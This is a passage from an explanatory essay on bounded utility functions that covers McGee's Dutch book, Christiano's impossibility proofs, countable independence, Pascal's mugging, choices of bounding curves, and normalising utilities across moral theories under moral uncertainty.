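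*Utility need not be bounded* warns that someone who prefers Savage's axioms because they imply a bound cannot, without circularity, use those axioms to justify the bound. They need another reason to believe in it. One reason would be that an agent without a bound harms itself by its own standards.

### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that an agent finds favourable individually but that together guarantee a loss. In *An airtight Dutch book* (1999), the philosopher Vann McGee constructed one for any agent that has unbounded utilities and gives positive probability to infinitely many possibilities. The essay *Trust in Bayes* notes that utility only has to grow without limit, so that the bookmaker can find stakes of any size.

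In a simple version, the world is in one of infinitely many states, and state n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. Bet k loses in state k, wins in state k + 1, and is void in every other state. All amounts are in units of utility.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | |
| Bet 1 | −1 | +4 | | | +1/2 |
| Bet 2 | | −5 | +12 | | +1/4 |
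| Bet 3 | | | −13 | +28 | +1/8 |
| Bet 4 (wins 60 in state 5) | | | | −29 | +1/16 |
| All bets | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In each bet, the win is half as likely as the loss, but its size is twice the loss plus 2. Bet k therefore has an expected value of 2⁻ᵏ, so the agent accepts it. The loss in the next bet is always 1 more than this win. An agent that takes all the bets therefore loses 1 in every state. In state 1, only the first bet counts, and the agent loses 1 on it. In every later state, the agent wins one bet and loses 1 more than that on the next.

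The expected values of the bets add up to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, yet the expected value of taking them all is −1. The first calculation averages each bet over the states and then adds up the bets. The second adds up the bets in each state and then averages over the states. The order makes no difference for finitely many bets with finite expected values, but it does for this infinite set of bets.

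After ten bets, for example, the agent loses 1 with probability 1,023/1,024 and wins 4,092 with probability 1/2,048. The win adds almost 2 to the expected value and the loss subtracts almost 1, leaving about 0.999. Each further bet moves the win to a less likely state and makes it larger, so its contribution stays close to 2. If the agent takes all the bets, it wins in no state.

A cap on the stakes stops the construction. Each loss must exceed the previous win, and each win must be more than twice the loss in the same bet, so the stakes more than double every time. If no stake can exceed 1,000, the bookmaker can't offer bet 8, because its loss is 509 and the agent would accept it only for a win above 1,018. With only the first seven bets, the agent still wins 508 in state 8, and the bets together have an expected value of 127/128.

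A bounded utility function has the same effect even if the amounts of money are unlimited. In each state, at most two bets change the agent's total, so the total eventually stops changing as bets are added. Because utility is bounded, the expected utility of the first K bets then approaches that of all the bets as K grows. If each extra bet improves on the ones already taken, the whole set can't be worse than no bets.

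### Replies to the Dutch book

An obvious reply is that nobody ever faces infinitely many bets. If the bookmaker stops at any point, the agent has made a series of bets with a positive expected value. McGee anticipates this reply in *An airtight Dutch book* and grants that the example doesn't matter for practical decisions, but would find it surprising if rationality worked only because people make finitely many choices. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, an essay in favour of bounded utilities, calls McGee's answer more poetic than satisfying.

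Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, question whether the agent should take all the bets. They describe a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve may take as many as she likes, but she loses her place in the Garden if she takes infinitely many, and staying there matters most to her. Taking any given piece leaves her better off, whichever others she takes, but she should not take them all.

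If Eve must choose all her pieces at once, her options are whole sets of pieces. Likewise, if the bets must be chosen all at once, the options are sets of bets. Taking the first K bets is worth 1 − 2⁻ᴷ, which rises with K, so no finite number of bets is best, but taking none is better than taking them all. Some sets have no expected value. If only the odd-numbered bets are taken, the states contribute −0.5, +1, −1.625, +1.75 and so on. The negative terms approach −2 and the positive terms approach +2, so the sum does not converge.

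If Eve instead decides piece by piece and cannot bind herself to a plan, she may lose her place even though each decision was rational. Arntzenius and colleagues blame her inability to bind herself, not her preferences. Since there is only one apple, Eve's utilities can be bounded. A bound therefore doesn't protect an agent from every infinite series of choices. The agent's utility must also be continuous, in roughly the sense that Wyeth and Hutter require, so that long finite plans have nearly the same utility as the infinite plan they approach.

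Arntzenius and colleagues also show that a bookmaker can profit from people with bounded utilities by dividing each bet among many of them. In the table, five people could share bet 2, each risking 1 to win 2.4, and thirteen could share bet 3. Each person's bet is favourable and the stakes are small. In state 3 the five win 12 and the thirteen lose 13, so the group loses 1, as it does in every other state. However, the bookmaker needs an unlimited supply of bettors. A single agent that applied one bounded utility function to the group's total winnings would not accept all these bets.

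A further reply, made by a commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, is that McGee's argument shows only that some series do not converge. The commenter's example is −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − 5 + 6 − …, which one can group as (−1 + 2) + (−3 + 4) + … to get plus infinity, or as −1 + (2 − 3) + (4 − 5) + … to get minus infinity. Nobody concludes that there must be a highest integer. The bets in the table have the same structure. Multiplied by their probabilities, the losses and wins are

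−0.5 + 1 − 1.25 + 1.5 − 1.625 + 1.75 − …

Grouping each loss with the win in the same bet gives 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, but grouping each win with the loss in the same state gives −1/2 − 1/4 − 1/8 − … = −1.

This reply identifies the problem correctly. The agent needs its total utility to be integrable, which is possible even if utilities are unbounded. Another commenter gives the example of an agent whose utility is the number of planets, in a universe that has n planets with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Utility has no limit, but its expected value is 2. A casino that pays in planets is then very unlikely to have enough to cover McGee's larger stakes. However, this agent is safe only under the right probabilities, while a bound would protect it under any.

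### Christiano's impossibility results

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published proofs that avoid adding up utilities. They concern only an agent's preferences between prospects, so one cannot dismiss them just by pointing to a sum that fails to converge. The weak version shows that no preferences have all of these properties:

- Antisymmetry: the agent never prefers A to B and also B to A.
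- Unbounded utilities: there are outcomes x₀, x₁, x₂, … such that an equal chance of x₀ and the next outcome in the list is always better than the current outcome for certain. Relative to x₀, each outcome after x₁ is therefore more than twice as good as the one before.
- Dominance: if each prospect in one list is worse than the corresponding prospect in another, then mixing the first list is worse than mixing the second with the same probabilities. The lists may be infinite.

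The agent need not have a utility function, and its preferences need not be complete or even transitive. An agent that maximizes the expected number of paperclips has the second property with the sequence 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on, since it prefers a 50% chance of 7 paperclips to 3 for certain.

The proof uses the prospect

P = ½x₀ + ¼x₁ + ⅛x₂ + 1/16 x₃ + …

In the paperclip case, this is a half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of 1 paperclip, an eighth chance of 3, and so on. Suppose that someone offers to exchange whatever the agent wins for a coin flip between nothing and the next larger prize. The agent prefers the coin flip to each prize, so by dominance the prospect with exchanges is better than P. But the exchanges turn P into

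½(½x₀ + ½x₁) + ¼(½x₀ + ½x₂) + ⅛(½x₀ + ½x₃) + …

The total chance of x₀ is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/2. The chance of x₁ is 1/4, that of x₂ is 1/8, and so on. These are the same chances as in P, so the agent prefers P to itself, which violates antisymmetry.

Someone could avoid the argument's conclusion by treating all prospects of infinite value as equally good, because then the exchanges do not improve P. In a follow-up, Christiano blocks this with a weaker form of dominance, in which replacing parts of a mixture with parts that are at least as good never makes the mixture worse. He also assumes that preferences are transitive and that a mixture of a better and a worse prospect ranks strictly between them.

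The conflict arises when the agent plays a St Petersburg game and looks at its prize. However large the prize is, the agent would exchange it for a gamble with a half chance of playing again and a half chance of nothing. By weak dominance, this gamble is at least as good as the original game. But it is a mixture of the game and nothing, so it must be strictly worse. The agent could avoid the contradiction by valuing a half chance of the game, or even a one-in-a-million chance, as highly as the game itself. Christiano finds this unappealing enough to reject such theories outright.

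### The strong version

The strong version applies to agents for whom outcomes can be both arbitrarily good and arbitrarily bad. It keeps antisymmetry and makes two other assumptions:

- Symmetric unbounded utilities: there is a neutral outcome and a sequence of alternately good and bad outcomes, starting with a good one, each more than twice as important as the last. A 1/3 chance of the next outcome therefore outweighs a 2/3 chance of the current one.
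- Weak dominance: if every prospect in a list is better than a certain outcome, then any mixture of them is better than that outcome too. If every prospect in the list is worse, the mixture is worse.

Suppose an agent receives outcomes worth +1, −3, +9, −27, +81 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. One can split this prospect into consecutive pairs, starting with +1 and −3. Within each pair, the first outcome is twice as likely as the second, so the first pair is worth 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 3 = −1/3. The next pair, +9 and −27, is worth −3. Every pair is worse than the neutral outcome, so the whole prospect must be worse too.

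We can instead leave +1 on its own and pair −3 with +9, which together are worth +1. The next pair, −27 and +81, is worth +9. Every part is now better than the neutral outcome, so the whole prospect must be better too. The agent would have to rank the same prospect both above and below the neutral outcome.

The regrouping is the same as in the series −1 + 2 − 3 + …, and the usual reply is again that the prospect has no value. But the agent's designer still has to give up weak dominance, antisymmetry, symmetric unbounded utilities or the assumption that the agent has preferences over all prospects. Christiano later became more sympathetic to violations of dominance, so he replaced it with a principle he considered even more robust: if an agent is indifferent between an outcome and each prospect in a list, it should be indifferent between that outcome and any mixture of those prospects.

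This principle leads to a contradiction if each outcome is exactly twice as important as the last, as with +1, −2, +4, −8 and so on. With probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, the contributions to the expected value are

½ − ½ + ½ − ½ + …

If the pairs start at the first outcome, each pair is exactly as good as the neutral outcome, so the whole prospect is too. If +1 is left unpaired, the pairs after it are again neutral, so the prospect is equivalent to a half chance of +1 and a half chance of the neutral outcome, which is better than neutral.

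The best general reply to Christiano is that he assumes preferences over arbitrary probability distributions. If an agent's possible prospects include mixtures of any two members but not every infinite mixture, one cannot always construct P. Some critics go further and suggest that an agent should only ever consider finitely many outcomes at a time. Christiano asks what it would then mean to have unbounded utilities. It could mean that each decision has finitely many outcomes, but a person might face infinitely many decisions. In that case, the choices Christiano's parents made about how to raise him had infinitely many possible outcomes, since they affected what he would do in each of those decisions. He thinks someone committed to unbounded utilities does best to give up preferences over probability distributions altogether.

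### Paying to avoid an exchange

Russell and Isaacs imagine Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and holds ticket A, for a St Petersburg game. Someone else holds ticket B, for a separate game with the same rules. He is coming to tell Lin how much ticket A has won, and will then offer her ticket B in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin can pay $50 now to avoid the meeting.

| Lin's plan | What she ends up with |
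|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the meeting | Ticket A, minus $50 |
| Meet and keep her ticket | Ticket A |
| Meet and exchange | Ticket B, minus $100 |

Lin knows that ticket A will win some finite amount. Once she learns that amount, ticket B, whose result will still be unknown, will be worth more to her than any finite amount, so she will pay $100 for it. For now, the two tickets offer the same chances, so she prefers losing $50 to losing $100 and pays the $50. This is a sure loss, because she could have met the man, kept ticket A and paid nothing. Kosonen retells the case and concludes that agents who would give up any sure good for a tiny chance of a large enough one can be exploited in this way if they also respect dominance.

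Lin makes at most two decisions, so the objection that nobody faces infinitely many bets does not apply. But the case requires a game with no highest prize, and Lin must trust that the other player and the bank will pay.

A bound would remove the problem. Suppose that Lin counts every prize above $2²⁰⁰ as exactly $2²⁰⁰, which makes each ticket worth $201 to her. If she learns that ticket A has won $64 or less, she pays $100 for ticket B and comes out ahead in expectation. If it has won $128 or more, she keeps it. Before the meeting, she can expect about

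63/64 × $101 + $195 ≈ $294,

where $195 is the contribution of the prizes she would keep. This is more than the $201 that ticket A is worth without the meeting, so she has no reason to pay to avoid it.

One could also advise Lin to resolve firmly, before the meeting, to keep her ticket. Russell and Isaacs consider this giving up on decision theory, because the theory would then guide her only when she makes the plan. Arntzenius and colleagues would reply, as they did about Eve, that Lin is merely unable to bind her future self. Other philosophers hold that rationality applies to each moment separately, so a person's choices at two times are like those of two people. Russell and Isaacs answer that these defences apply equally to agents who violate the ordinary sure-thing principle in finite cases, so anyone who accepts them loses one of the main arguments for expected utility theory.

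### Countable independence

Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's problem to countable independence, a principle that extends independence to infinite mixtures. It applies to two mixtures of prospects, one of X₁, X₂, … and one of Y₁, Y₂, …, with the same probabilities p₁, p₂, … that sum to 1. If each Yᵢ is at least as good as Xᵢ, the mixture of the Ys must be at least as good as the mixture of the Xs. If some Yᵢ with positive probability is also strictly better than Xᵢ, the mixture of the Ys must be strictly better. Christiano's dominance follows from countable independence.

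A St Petersburg game violates countable independence. We can describe the game as a mixture of its prizes, or as a mixture of infinitely many copies of the game itself. Each copy is better than the prize it replaces, so countable independence would make the game better than itself.

Lin would prefer ticket B if she learned what ticket A had won, whatever the amount, and would prefer ticket A if she learned what ticket B had won. She cannot hold both preferences when she knows neither result. Before the meeting, she would rather not learn what ticket A has won, although the information is free and relevant to her choice. She also has reason to ignore good advice from a friend who shares her preferences and knows ticket A's result, even though she can see in advance that the friend would tell her to pay for the exchange whatever that result was.

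Some people think such principles are reliable only when there are finitely many possibilities. Russell and Isaacs reply that questions with infinitely many possible answers are ordinary. Before someone looks out of a window, there is no finite list of everything that might be outside and exactly how it might look. Russell and Isaacs see no reason learning the answer to such a question should make dominated choices acceptable.

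Assigning infinite utilities does not help Lin either, because no outcome, monetary or otherwise, has the same value as her ticket. The ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But it is sure to pay a finite sum, so it is worth less than anything that is better than every finite sum, as true love perhaps is.

Even so, countable independence does not quite imply that utilities are bounded. Suppose that Maggie can go to the aquarium, go to the park or stay at home. She always prefers the prospect with the higher chance of the aquarium, and considers the chance of the park only to break ties. She therefore prefers any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the park for certain. Her preferences violate continuity, so no assignment of single real numbers to the three outcomes can represent them. But they satisfy countable independence, because the chance of the aquarium can double only until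 it reaches 1, and so she never faces an endless series of prospects that keep doubling in value.

Russell and Isaacs prove that complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence if and only if they can be represented by a list of bounded utilities. The agent compares prospects by the expected value of the first utility and turns to a later one only when all the earlier ones are tied. If a designer gives every outcome a single number and ranks prospects by expected value, the list has only one utility, which must be bounded to satisfy countable independence.

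The principle may still be too strong. Arntzenius and colleagues imagine Methuselah, who says he would give up a certain $1 for any chance of living longer, however small, if the extra life were long enough. His preferences seem coherent, but they require unbounded utilities, because with a bound some chances would be too small for him to accept, however many years they offered. Russell and Isaacs agree that Methuselah's preferences seem fine, and they find similar cases about saving large numbers of people even more persuasive. They also point out that if he is offered a St Petersburg game in years of life, he has Lin's problem. They are not sure what to think, and consider it entirely reasonable to be suspicious of countable independence.

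## Choosing where the bounds lie and how utility approaches them

Any finite bound makes expected utilities exist, so the formal arguments give no reason to choose one bound over another. A designer who bounds an agent's utility must still choose how good an outcome has to be before its utility nears the limit, and how utility rises up to that point. Both choices affect how the agent handles ordinary goods and risks.

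### Rescaling and squashing

Rescaling and squashing are two easily confused ways to fit a utility function into the interval [0,1]. Rescaling doesn't change the agent's choices, but it only works on a function that is already bounded. For example, dividing the number of good lives by a trillion gives a function that exceeds 1 when there are more than a trillion good lives. Squashing applies a curve that levels off, which can make an unbounded function bounded but changes how the agent chooses under risk.

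Participants in a forum discussion, *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, trace the difference to uncertainty. If an agent knew the outcome of every action, only the ranking of outcomes would matter, and any increasing curve preserves that ranking. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too, which is why the agent that valued n paperclips at n/(n + 1) wanted better odds than one that counted them.

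The designer must also have the agent add up everything that matters in an outcome and apply the curve to that total before averaging over outcomes. Averaging first achieves nothing, because a rising curve leaves finite averages in the same order and cannot fix an average that is infinite or undefined.

Bounding the value of each good separately causes a different problem. Suppose a dollar is worth a thousandth of a life, and only lives go through a curve, say n/(n + 1,000) for n lives saved. The 1,000,001st life then adds about 10⁻⁹ to utility, while a dollar, still valued at a thousandth of the first life, adds about 10⁻⁶, so the agent would let someone die to gain a dollar. If it applied the curve to the combined value of lives and dollars instead, it would save the life.

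### Three curves

Suppose value depends only on the number of good lives, n, and the designer picks a number of lives, K, as the scale. The simplest method is clipping, min(n/K, 1), which counts lives in full up to K and ignores the rest. Cramér's first remedy for the St Petersburg game was in effect clipping. The slow curve, n/(n + K), and the fast curve, 1 − e^(−n/K), approach 1 without reaching it.

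| Utility of | K lives | 10K lives | 100K lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow curve | 0.5 | 0.909 | 0.990 |
| Fast curve | 0.632 | 0.99995 | 1 − 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |

While n is far below K, the choice of curve hardly matters, since each life adds about 1/K under all three. The curves differ at larger n. With clipping, an agent that already has K lives would do nothing to gain another. With the slow curve, the distance to the bound falls roughly tenfold whenever the number of lives grows tenfold, and an agent with 10K lives would accept a risk of up to 8% of losing them all in order to reach 100K. With the fast curve, the distance shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for every additional K lives, and the same agent would accept a risk of at most 1 in 22,000 for the same gain.

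The fast curve can also turn into clipping by accident, because standard 64-bit arithmetic rounds 1 − e^(−n/K) to exactly 1 once n exceeds about 38 times K. The agent then can't distinguish between larger values of n. Storing the distance to the bound, e^(−n/K), instead of the utility delays this until n is much larger.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the St Petersburg paradox illustrates clipping with ice cream. Someone enjoys every tablespoon equally up to a pint (32 tablespoons) and enjoys nothing beyond that. A St Petersburg game that pays in tablespoons is then worth six tablespoons. This is plausible for ice cream, but a cap of $32 on money would make $10,000 no better than $32. Raising the cap to $17 million makes the game worth slightly more than $25, which fits the philosopher Ian Hacking's estimate that few people would pay even $25 to play.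 But most people who have considered the matter deny that there is any sum beyond which another dollar has no value.

The slow and fast curves avoid this objection because every extra unit adds some utility. But a curve that flattens can still rise without limit, as the logarithm does. Beckstead and Thomas (2020), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, point out that the utility of each additional unit must fall fast enough to keep the total bounded.

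They also distinguish two reasons for using such a curve. One might think that value itself has a limit, so the trillionth life improves the world less than the first. Or one might think that every life adds the same value but that a sure good is better than a gamble with the same expected value, in which case the curve expresses an attitude to risk. The two views can lead to identical choices but require different evidence about where the bound should lie.

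### Pascal's mugging

The bound matters most when somebody promises or threatens something enormous. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI researcher Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill a gigantic number of people unless paid five dollars. The number is far larger than the tower of more than seven trillion 3s in the simulated-lives example, yet it takes only a few symbols to write. A prior based on program length therefore gives the threat a probability that is tiny, but still far greater than one divided by the number of people.

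One commenter replied that the stranger might just as well kill the people if he does get the money, so the possibilities cancel, but they would have to cancel exactly. People keep their word somewhat more often than chance would predict, and any imbalance, multiplied by so large a number, outweighs everything else. Yudkowsky was worried about AI because a person would dismiss the stranger, while an agent that simply computes expected utilities would act on the result. He had discussed a variant of the problem with de Blanc and others in 2006, and had no satisfactory solution.

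The philosopher Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, turned the threat into a promise and supplied numbers. His mugger has forgotten to bring a gun, so he offers Pascal a deal. Pascal's utility is the number of happy days of life, without limit, and the contents of his wallet are worth one such day. He gives a probability of one in 10 quadrillion, or 10⁻¹⁶, to the mugger's having magical powers and using them to keep any promise, however extravagant. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, or 10¹⁸. The expected gain is

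10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 days,

and Pascal hands over his wallet. No infinite quantity appears anywhere in the calculation. Had Pascal named a smaller probability, the mugger could have promised more.

A bound prevents this last move. Suppose that an agent's utilities lie between 0 and 1, that paying the mugger lowers its utility by 10⁻⁹, and that it believes the promise with probability 10⁻¹². Since a kept promise cannot raise its utility by more than 1, the promise adds at most 10⁻¹² to its expected utility, a thousandth of what it loses by paying. The agent therefore refuses, however much the mugger promises. The same calculation applies to threats, because carrying one out cannot lower the agent's utility by more than 1. The mugger can succeed only by becoming more believable. Once the probability exceeds 10⁻⁹, a large enough promise may make paying worthwhile.

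*Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, an essay on gwern.net, describes a rule that, unlike clipping, counts any value above the bound as 0. With a bound of 20 billion, an offer of 100 quadrillion is worth nothing, so the agent refuses. But this agent would also prefer 20 billion to 21 billion, so the mugger could improve his offer by promising less. Clipping counts the offer as 20 billion. At a probability of one in a quadrillion, its expected value is 0.00002, still far less than the 20 the mugger asks for.

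### Measuring the bound in ordinary goods

How much protection the agent has depends on how much utility it loses by paying, measured on the same scale, and therefore on K. The range from 0 to 1 alone doesn't determine this. Suppose that Bostrom's Pascal uses the slow curve, with K measured in happy days, and expects a life much shorter than K. Giving up a day then lowers his utility by about 1/K.

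| K, in happy days | Cost of one day | Expected gain from the promise | Does he pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁶ | No |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹⁶ | No |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Yes |

Pascal's utility stays below 1 in every row. In the last row, however, a day is such a small part of the range that the promise is worth about 50 times as much as a day. The mugger cannot succeed if K is below about 10¹⁶, the reciprocal of the probability Pascal assigned to the mugger keeping his promise.

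Kosonen makes the same point with a harsher bargain. Satan offers Pascal a tiny chance of an enormous number of happy planets, but everyone on Earth suffers for fifty years each time the chance fails. Satan repeats the offer some 20 million times, so accepting every time means almost certain torture for a billion years. Kosonen notes that Pascal would accept even if his utility were bounded in both directions, provided the bounds were remote enough.

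Setting K low also has a drawback, because it leaves little difference in utility between very large outcomes. Suppose an agent uses the slow curve with a K of 1,000 lives. The difference in utility between saving a million people and saving a billion is then about 0.001, roughly the same as between saving one person and saving none. With the fast curve, the difference between a million and a billion would be zero to more than 400 decimal places.

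A participant in the *Why aren’t bounded utilities the default assumption?* thread called a bound an uneasy compromise between falling for improbable promises and passing up real opportunities. He had in mind the view that human extinction is so bad mainly because it would prevent a vast future population. Suppose an agent should be willing to exchange 10¹⁰ good lives for a 1-in-1,000 chance of 10¹⁶ and otherwise none. With the slow curve, this requires a K of about 10¹³. A mugger who asks for something worth a single life then succeeds if the agent gives his promise a probability of only about one in 10 trillion, at least while the number of lives is well below K.

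A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a bound at a practical level looks like insensitivity to scale, while an astronomical one is no different in practice from having none. The essay's author replied that his own bound lies above his hopes for humanity's future, but not wildly above them. This is a reasonable answer to Yudkowsky's mugger, who names a number incomparably larger than any plausible future population. It works less well against a moderately credible mugger, because one person's sacrifice counts for very little when K is large enough for a whole civilisation's future.

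### Where a bound could come from

For an agent that pursues its own pleasure, *Notes on Pascal's Mugging* considers a biological limit, found by multiplying the greatest pleasure the agent can feel at any moment by the length of its life. But somebody might later extend the agent's life or increase its capacity for pleasure, and so raise the limit. Limits are harder to set for goals outside the agent. If its mission is to reduce the suffering of all mankind, and mankind keeps growing, facts about the agent don't set a fixed limit on the mission.

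The essay also imagines an immortal agent that reaches its limit after a million years and then starves, because every action has become equally worthless. This can happen with clipping, but under the slow and fast curves there is always something to gain, and an agent that maximizes expected utility will pursue a gain of 10⁻¹² if nothing else is at stake. The agent accepts less risk for a further gain as it nears the bound, but a commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* who feared it would still end up "jaded beyond all caring" was confusing utility with enthusiasm.

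*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* looks for the bound by introspection. When its author pictures an ideal world and tries to improve it, whether by adding people or by making one person happier, each change seems to help less than the last, as though the world were approaching an optimum. When he imagines making a terrible world worse, he likewise seems to approach a lower limit. If he valued paperclips instead, he could keep adding more without ever feeling close to an optimum. He allows that other people's values may not work this way.

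This is evidence about the shape of the curve, but weak evidence about K. People who offer no more to save 20,000 birds than 2,000 would probably feel that the returns were diminishing even if they believed on reflection that every bird counts equally. Another commenter suspected that the impression of diminishing returns comes from people getting used to good things.

In the thread *Why aren't bounded utilities the default assumption?*, one participant saw "no principled way to choose the bound". Another answered that there is no principled way to choose a utility function either. The first replied that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory takes preferences as given and derives the utility function from them. But preferences that determine a bounded utility function also determine its bound. Suppose a person would give up saving one life for a one-in-a-billion chance of saving enough others,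 but not for any smaller chance, however many lives it might save. With any of the three curves, that person's K is about a billion.

This method's weakness is that hardly anyone has a settled preference between one in a billion and one in a trillion, and the two answers give values of K that differ by a factor of a thousand. But a designer can at least see what is at stake in choosing between them, which is harder when the question is how good the best possible world would be.

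A designer might instead derive K from the resources of the known universe. If the universe turned out to be much larger, an agent already at 99.999% of its maximum would not take even a 1-in-50,000 risk of losing everything in order to expand. Measuring utility as the share of achievable good that the agent achieves would let the bound adjust to the size of the universe. But saving a billion people would then count for almost nothing if the universe could hold vastly more.

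A more ambitious proposal weights lives by complexity. It assumes that every world a program can describe exists, so an agent has to decide how much to care about each world, not how likely it is to be real. Each life gets a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes its world and picks out that life. If no program is the beginning of another, these weights cannot add up to more than 1, however many lives there are.

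The program has to pick out the individual life for this to work. If the weight depended only on the world, a simple world with a gigantic population would still have a gigantic value. Picking out one of N lives takes about log₂ N bits on top of the c bits that describe the world. Each life therefore weighs about 2⁻ᶜ/N, and all N together weigh about 2⁻ᶜ, however large N is. Within a given world, saving twice as many people still does roughly twice as much good, so the proposal bounds utility without neglecting large numbers in ordinary choices.

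Yudkowsky had considered making worlds less probable if they take a lot of computation. He worried that an agent would then have to believe that the galaxies are lights painted on a backdrop, since these would take less computation. Weighting lives by complexity does not require false beliefs about the galaxies, because it changes how much the agent cares about each life and not what it expects to see. But no program can compute the weights exactly, and they depend on the programming language. The proposal also replaces an arbitrary number with a controversial moral principle, since it is hard to see why a person should matter less for living in a crowded world that takes longer to describe.

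### The lower bound

Nothing so far requires the limits on good and bad to be equally far from neutral. If v is the total value of an outcome, negative when the bad outweighs the good, then v/(|v| + K) is a symmetrical version of the slow curve. It runs from −1 to 1 and can be rescaled to [0,1]. Many people who accept the upper half of this curve object to the lower half.

A lower bound implies that further suffering eventually matters less and less as it accumulates. Some moral theories hold that further suffering in a life becomes more urgent, and others that it always matters equally, but Beckstead and Thomas see little to recommend the view that it matters less. A lower bound also makes an agent seek risks. With the symmetrical curve, K miserable lives for certain have a utility of −0.5, while an even chance of 4K or none has an expected utility of −0.4. The agent therefore prefers the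 gamble, although it doubles the expected number of victims.

Kosonen gives an example of two prospects that depend on a coin toss. In prospect C, heads brings many unhappy lives and tails brings one person a lollipop. In prospect D, heads brings far more unhappy lives and tails brings two people lollipops. Near the lower bound, the additional misery reduces utility very little, so the agent may choose D to get the second lollipop.

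How soon this happens depends on the curve. If a lollipop is worth 10⁻⁹, an agent with the slow curve accepts any amount of further misery in exchange for one only once there are about a billion times K unhappy lives. The threshold is about 21K with the fast curve and K with clipping. Someone who must have a lower bound but dislikes it therefore has a reason to choose the slow curve.

Utility needs a lower bound as well as an upper one. An upper bound alone does not protect an agent from threats like the one Yudkowsky's mugger makes. De Blanc's theorem also has a counterpart for a universal agent whose utility has no lower limit. Under the same conditions, every policy has an expected utility that is minus infinity or undefined.

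A designer can compromise by moving the lower bound further down. Suppose good outcomes still range from 0 to 1 but bad ones go down to −10,000, with the first bad life as bad as the first good life is good. Bad lives then count almost in full up to numbers far beyond K. But in the earlier example, where paying lowers utility by 10⁻⁹, a threat with a probability of 10⁻¹² can now carry an expected loss ten times as large. Once the designer rescales the function to [0,1], all the good outcomes lie within the top ten-thousandth of the interval.

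## Putting several moralities on one interval

A designer may have to bound more than one utility function, because nobody can be sure which morality an agent should follow. Here a morality is a moral theory expressed as a utility function, and the agent's credence in a morality is the probability the agent assigns to its being right. To weigh moralities against each other, the agent needs a scale on which it can add their values.

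### Weighing moralities by credence

The most common proposal is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness under a morality is the utility that the morality assigns to it. If the agent has credences c₁, c₂, … in moralities with utility functions u₁, u₂, …, it picks the option a with the highest value of

c₁u₁(a) + c₂u₂(a) + …

If the option's outcome is uncertain, each uᵢ(a) is an expected utility.

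*Constraints on rational decision-making under moral uncertainty* (Hänni and Popper, 2023) illustrates the sum with a person who is 80% confident that animal welfare doesn't matter and 20% confident that it matters as much as human welfare. Eating meat gives the person 10 units of welfare and takes 100 from an animal. The expected choiceworthiness of eating meat is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (10 − 100) = −10, while that of abstaining is 0. The person should therefore abstain, even though they think eating meat is probably fine.

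An alternative is to follow whichever morality is most likely to be right, as the philosopher Edward Gracely recommended in 1996. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord object that this ignores how much is at stake. They imagine Susan, who is evenly split on whether chimpanzees' welfare matters. Two of her options are each permissible on one view and extremely wrong on the other, and a third is slightly wrong on both. The third option seems sensible, but nobody who follows a single morality would choose it.

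Gracely's rule also depends on how one counts moralities. Someone with 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival would follow utilitarianism. If they then noticed that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions and gave 30% to each, they would follow the rival instead. Expected choiceworthiness would hardly change, because the two versions together would contribute almost the same total as before.

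MacAskill and colleagues also argue that moral uncertainty should be treated like uncertainty about facts. Suppose Sophie is unsure whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether this is because she doesn't know what chickens experience or because she doesn't know what makes something a person. It would be strange if she had to work out which kind of uncertainty she has before deciding whether to eat a chicken.

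Some philosophers reject the whole project because they think that what people ought to do depends on the true morality, whatever they believe about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* calls this view externalism. It is little help to a designer who must give the agent a utility function without knowing which morality is true.

### The trouble with adding raw scores

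Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in morality 1 and 0.4 in morality 2, and must choose between options A, B and C.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality 1 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Morality 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Weighted sum | 6 | 400 | 284.8 |
| Morality 1 on [0,1] | 1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Morality 2 on [0,1] | 0 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Weighted sum on [0,1] | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.76 |

The raw sum selects B, the worst option according to the likelier morality. Rescaling a utility function leaves its preferences unchanged, so the large numbers in the second row are not evidence that morality 2 has more at stake. If the designer multiplied every score of morality 1 by 1,000, the weighted sums would be 6,000, 400 and 5,080, and A would have the highest.

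The lower half of the table uses zero-one normalisation, which gives each morality's worst option the value 0 and its best option the value 1. C now wins because it is fairly good according to both moralities.

The raw sum equals 6 times the normalised score of morality 1 plus 400 times that of morality 2. It therefore ranks the options as an agent using the normalised scores would if its credence in morality 2 were 400/406, or 98.5%. More generally, Hänni and Popper note that one can read any positive weights as the agent's actual credences multiplied by a choice of scale for each morality, so one cannot separate credence from scale using the weights alone.

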